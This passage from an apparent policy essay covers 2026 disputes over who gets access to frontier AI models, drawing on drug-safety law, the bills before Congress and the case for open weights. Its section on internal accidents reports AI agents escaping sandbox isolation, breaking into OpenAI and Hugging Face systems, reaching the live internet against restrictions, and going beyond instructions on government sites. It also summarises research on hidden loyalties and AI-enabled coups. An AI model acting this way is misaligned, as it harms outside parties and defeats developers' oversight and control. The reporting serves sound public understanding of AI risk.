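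Shevlane's other reply is that handing out copies does not necessarily spread power. He borrowed the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between freedom to act and power over what other people do. Someone who downloads a model is free to use it but gains no say in how anyone else uses it. Shevlane also doubted that the weakest people benefit most when everyone can get a technology. If handcuffs are on sale everywhere, the police gain more than the public because the law lets the police make arrests. Similarly, AI surveillance software helps employers more than employees, who cannot use it to monitor their bosses.

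The handcuffs comparison suits tools that are useful mainly to people who already have authority. It is less convincing for a model that finds security holes. A bank can hire experts to find them, but a volunteer who maintains a small program usually can't, so the volunteer may gain more from the model.

### Who got access in 2026

Large American companies joined Glasswing first, and a wider international group followed in June. The vetting rules Anthropic introduced in October favoured established firms, so a new two-person security firm might not qualify even if it did good work.

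Foreign members also depended on the US government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, overstates the exclusion by arguing that American controls shut out every other country. Anthropic widened access to Mythos abroad on the same day that President Trump signed an order giving his government an early look at new models. But the Fable shutdown ten days later showed allied countries that Washington could cut them off overnight.

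Some countries were already looking for alternatives. In Britain, a group of companies that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Latin American countries have Latam-GPT, and Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. RUSI doubts that many countries can become fully independent, but expects restrictions to push developing economies towards Chinese open-weight models. That would reduce American sales, and it would also reduce safety because no developer could monitor the copies or switch them off.

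### What outside researchers can examine

Anyone with the right hardware can examine the internals of an open-weight model, but the developer of a hosted model decides what researchers see. According to RUSI, some security researchers with special access did not know what kind of access they had or how far they could go in testing. Evaluators have no agreed standard for adequate access. The EU's Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, asks them to provide "appropriate access" without defining it.

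Developers did give some outsiders access, such as the two organisations that tested Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. But an evaluator who needs the developer's permission has a reason not to embarrass the developer, and the developer can choose evaluators it expects to be friendly. A legal right to access, as Shevlane suggested, would reduce both problems. The EU's AI Act partly provides one, since the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

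American arrangements are still voluntary. In September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute told Senate leaders that neither lawmakers nor the public had meaningful insight into unreleased models, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. That month six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a safety accord with the White House. They have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

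### Safety rules that protect a seller

Some safety restrictions on medicines have also kept out competitors. A company that wants to sell a generic drug must test its copy against the brand-name original, and the FDA says this typically requires 1,500 to 5,000 units of the original. The company would normally buy them from a wholesaler, but many drugs with a strict REMS (an FDA-required safety program) aren't available from ordinary wholesalers. The generic company then has to ask the manufacturer, which stands to lose most of its sales of the drug if the test succeeds.

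Some manufacturers cited their REMS and refused to sell samples to generic companies. Celgene, for example, gave safety reasons for refusing to sell Mylan samples of thalidomide and lenalidomide, two cancer drugs with a risk of birth defects. Mylan sued in 2014. The law already forbade manufacturers to use REMS conditions to block competitors. The FDA would confirm in writing that a generic company's precautions were adequate, but it had no power to make the manufacturer sell.

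Congress responded with the CREATES Act in December 2019. A generic company can now sue a manufacturer that does not supply enough samples on reasonable commercial terms. The manufacturer generally has 31 days from the request to supply them. If the drug has binding REMS conditions, the generic company must first get the FDA's authorisation, so the agency decides whether the test is safe. A court can order the sale and, if the manufacturer had no legitimate business reason to refuse, impose a penalty of up to its revenue from the drug during the delay.

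The Act also made it easier for generic companies to set up a separate, comparable safety programme. Previously, they usually had to share one with the original manufacturer, which could delay them by drawing out the negotiations. Jazz Pharmaceuticals patented the computer system that controlled the distribution of sodium oxybate, and listed the patent with the FDA in a way that could hold up competing products. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld an order to remove the listing.

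Estimates of the cost vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In a 2014 study for the generic industry's trade association, which wanted the law to change, the economist Alex Brill put the whole cost of delays from REMS and similar restrictions at $5.4 billion a year in lost savings. About $1.8 billion of that fell on the federal government. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated how much the CREATES Act alone would recover. It expected the law to improve the federal budget by a little under $4 billion over ten years, or less than $400 million a year, which is still a large sum for a side effect of safety rules.

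A company can also restrict a drug's distribution without a safety order. Turing Pharmaceuticals raised the price of Daraprim, which treats a parasitic infection, from $17.50 to $750 a tablet in 2015 and kept it in a closed distribution system that made samples hard to buy. The FDA had not required a REMS for the drug. The commercial motive was easier to identify here than with thalidomide, which also posed a real danger.

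Anthropic is in a similar position with security software. It decides which security firms may use its relaxed models to serve clients, while selling its own security product, Claude Security. It has a good safety reason to reject tools that let strangers direct the model, and there is no public evidence that it has turned down a rival to protect its sales. But a rejected firm can only reapply to Anthropic. The FDA now examines safety objections to supplying drug samples, but no agency can do the same for Anthropic's objections.

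Robotaxi operators could gain market power because fleets are expensive to start. An operator needs maps, depots, remote staff and permits before it earns any fares in a city, but can then add cars for much less than a rival would spend to start. Bryant Walker Smith and Matthew Wansley, who favour fleets on safety grounds, worry that a few operators could dominate local transport. If residents sold their cars and human taxi drivers quit, those operators could raise fares or neglect poorer districts. For now, passengers have other ways to travel, and Tesla competes with Waymo in several cities. Private ownership would spread control only if owners could run their cars without the maker's permission, which Cybercab buyers can't do.

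### Government approval of customers

Shevlane hoped that governments would set standards for developers' decisions. In 2026, US government involvement began with an executive order and a series of requests. In the order, signed on June 2, Trump told federal agencies to build a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release. According to RUSI, a classified threshold determines which models it covers.

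That framework did not yet exist when OpenAI previewed its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the government. On June 26 the company announced that, at the administration's request, it would release the model first to a small group of partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear customers before they could use Sol. OpenAI described the process in softer terms, saying that it shared names and officials gave feedback.

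Under OpenAI's own published rules, Sol did not need a limited release. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI placed it below its "Cyber Critical" threshold. The company called the limited release a short-term step towards general availability within weeks, and said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the "long-term default".

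Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a system with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Roytburg and Nolan write that critics fear officials could favour some companies over others, because there are no published criteria and no appeal.

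A developer may also find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. Before the Fable order, the government had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had sued. RUSI argues that a company in that position has little leverage, especially when developers negotiate separately. It also notes that early cooperation can help a developer win government contracts. Shevlane noted that a developer that hosts its own model can refuse to let a government use it for repression. But a government with contracts and export controls can put pressure on that developer.

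### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to replace these informal arrangements. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
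|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act**, revised version | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| **SAFE AI Act**, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, with tests before internal use as well as before release |

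The MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and it would let the regulator limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. It is the only one of the bills with a Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

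The proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. An earlier FRONTIER Act from July would have overridden new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group that praised the bill.

Companies are trying to shape the outcome. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. He thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

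### Published criteria and decisions case by case

Officials who decide case by case can act on a danger nobody foresaw when the rules were written, and can use intelligence they cannot publish. They can also restrict a model even if its developer has kept it just below a numerical threshold. These advantages matter when a new model can have abilities that no existing rule mentions, as Mythos Preview did in April.

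The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat similar cases alike. A customer left off the Sol list had no criterion to meet and no ruling to challenge. The law on REMS, by contrast, lists what the FDA must consider before it restricts a drug, and courts can check the agency's reasoning. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Hawaii ruled that the FDA had not properly justified its restrictions on mifepristone.

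Published criteria do not guarantee good decisions. Clozapine's rules were public for decades while they kept some patients from getting the drug, and Celgene cited a safety programme with public rules as its reason for refusing to supply a competitor. But Congress could see what manufacturers were doing and write a specific remedy, and patients could tell an FDA committee how the clozapine rules had harmed them. Secret criteria make such corrections much harder.

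Published rules can allow some of this flexibility. A law could let officials halt a model at once in an emergency, then require them to give reasons within a fixed number of days and let the developer appeal. Officials could show sensitive evidence to a judge in private.

Any approval rule also needs people who can carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to pass tests before release will be effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has the staff and tools to keep up. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could. If the centre falls behind, officials will have to delay models they haven't tested or approve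 them without proper checks.

### Accidents inside the company

Rules about release do not apply to a model that its developer never releases. If a developer lets only its employees use its strongest system, customers cannot misuse it, but the system can still cause an accident that harms people outside the company.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident from 2026. The company was testing its models' hacking ability, with some safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Vetting customers could not have prevented this because no customer was involved.

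Internal use can also reveal faults before customers encounter them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a few staff tried a model trained to work on long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended their access and used the failures to design new tests. A month later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Misalignment means a model acts in ways its developer did not intend.

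On September 20 an AI agent in an OpenAI training run got past network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. The agent was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

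That same week OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another they reposted public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the AI evaluator Transluce said separately that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed that, and the department said it had found no evidence of impact on its site.

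Work on the most capable models resumed on October 1. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes stronger isolation, which the company tested by having its best models look for ways out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards under which frontier training has no live internet access and the models keep testing the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also reviews the evidence before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

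The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, so the system helps only after staff or software have noticed a problem. The safety cases are also new. In late September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. California requires a safety case from companies that want to run driverless cars, but OpenAI writes and judges its own.

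### Less scrutiny and unequal advantage

Transluce could investigate the summer incidents because the agents had interacted with someone else's website. Outsiders can't detect an accident that stays inside a developer's network. A California law that took effect in January 2026 partly addresses this. It requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the state sees only these summaries, which the developers write themselves.

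*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, had warned about this before the incidents. It argued that companies would use their best systems for AI research long before releasing them. A misaligned system could then influence the design of its successors or gather resources without anyone noticing. Even if the systems behaved well, a company could pull far ahead while its public products showed little sign of it. The paper recommended written rules on who may use such systems internally and for what, a body to oversee them, and reports to the government.

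*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the most extreme result of such a lead. Anyone trying to seize a country illegally has traditionally needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that check. The paper identifies several ways this could happen. Leaders could replace human staff with AI loyal to them personally, somebody could build a secret loyalty into a model that others rely on, or a small group could have exclusive use of systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

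Restricted distribution most directly affects the danger of exclusive use. A developer that shares its best model with nobody has the greatest advantage, and one that shares it with only one government may give that government the same advantage over its opponents. The researchers recommended giving several institutions access to powerful systems so that they can check one another. They also recommended rules against misuse by senior staff and audits for hidden loyalties. Vetted access for courts, legislatures and rival companies would therefore reduce this danger without making the weights public.

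The scenario depends on a large gap in ability, but the leading models released in 2026 were only months apart. A company's unreleased models could be further ahead. If they greatly speed up its research, a six-month lead could matter much more than it does today.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open weights can accept that some people will misuse them and still argue that restriction is more dangerous. Restriction usually protects against misuse for a few months, until an equivalent model appears. Dependence on a few companies could last much longer, especially if hospitals, schools and governments come to rely on models that someone else can withdraw. On June 12, every Fable customer lost access, while anyone running a downloaded model could keep using it.

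Open weights also let people check a developer's claims without its permission. Researchers can repeat a safety test, look for hidden behaviour and publish results the developer dislikes. Companies can compete on price to run the same model, and customers can change supplier without changing models. Defenders who were overlooked when an approved list was drawn up get the same tools as those on it, as Hugging Face did when it used an open-weight model to respond to a breach. If the best open model is only months behind the best closed one, no single company or government can keep a decisive advantage for long.

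This case is persuasive about power, but it depends on developers continuing to release weights. A company that releases weights today can keep its next model private, so users still depend on its decisions for anything better. Most people also lack the hardware to run the largest models and would still rent access from a hosting company, though they would have more companies to choose from.

Shevlane's distinction between freedom and power also poses a problem for supporters of open weights. People harmed by a downloaded model never agreed to its release, and they cannot vote to take it back. This objection is weak when an equally capable model is already free to download, but much stronger when a model is as far ahead of the open models as Mythos Preview was in April.
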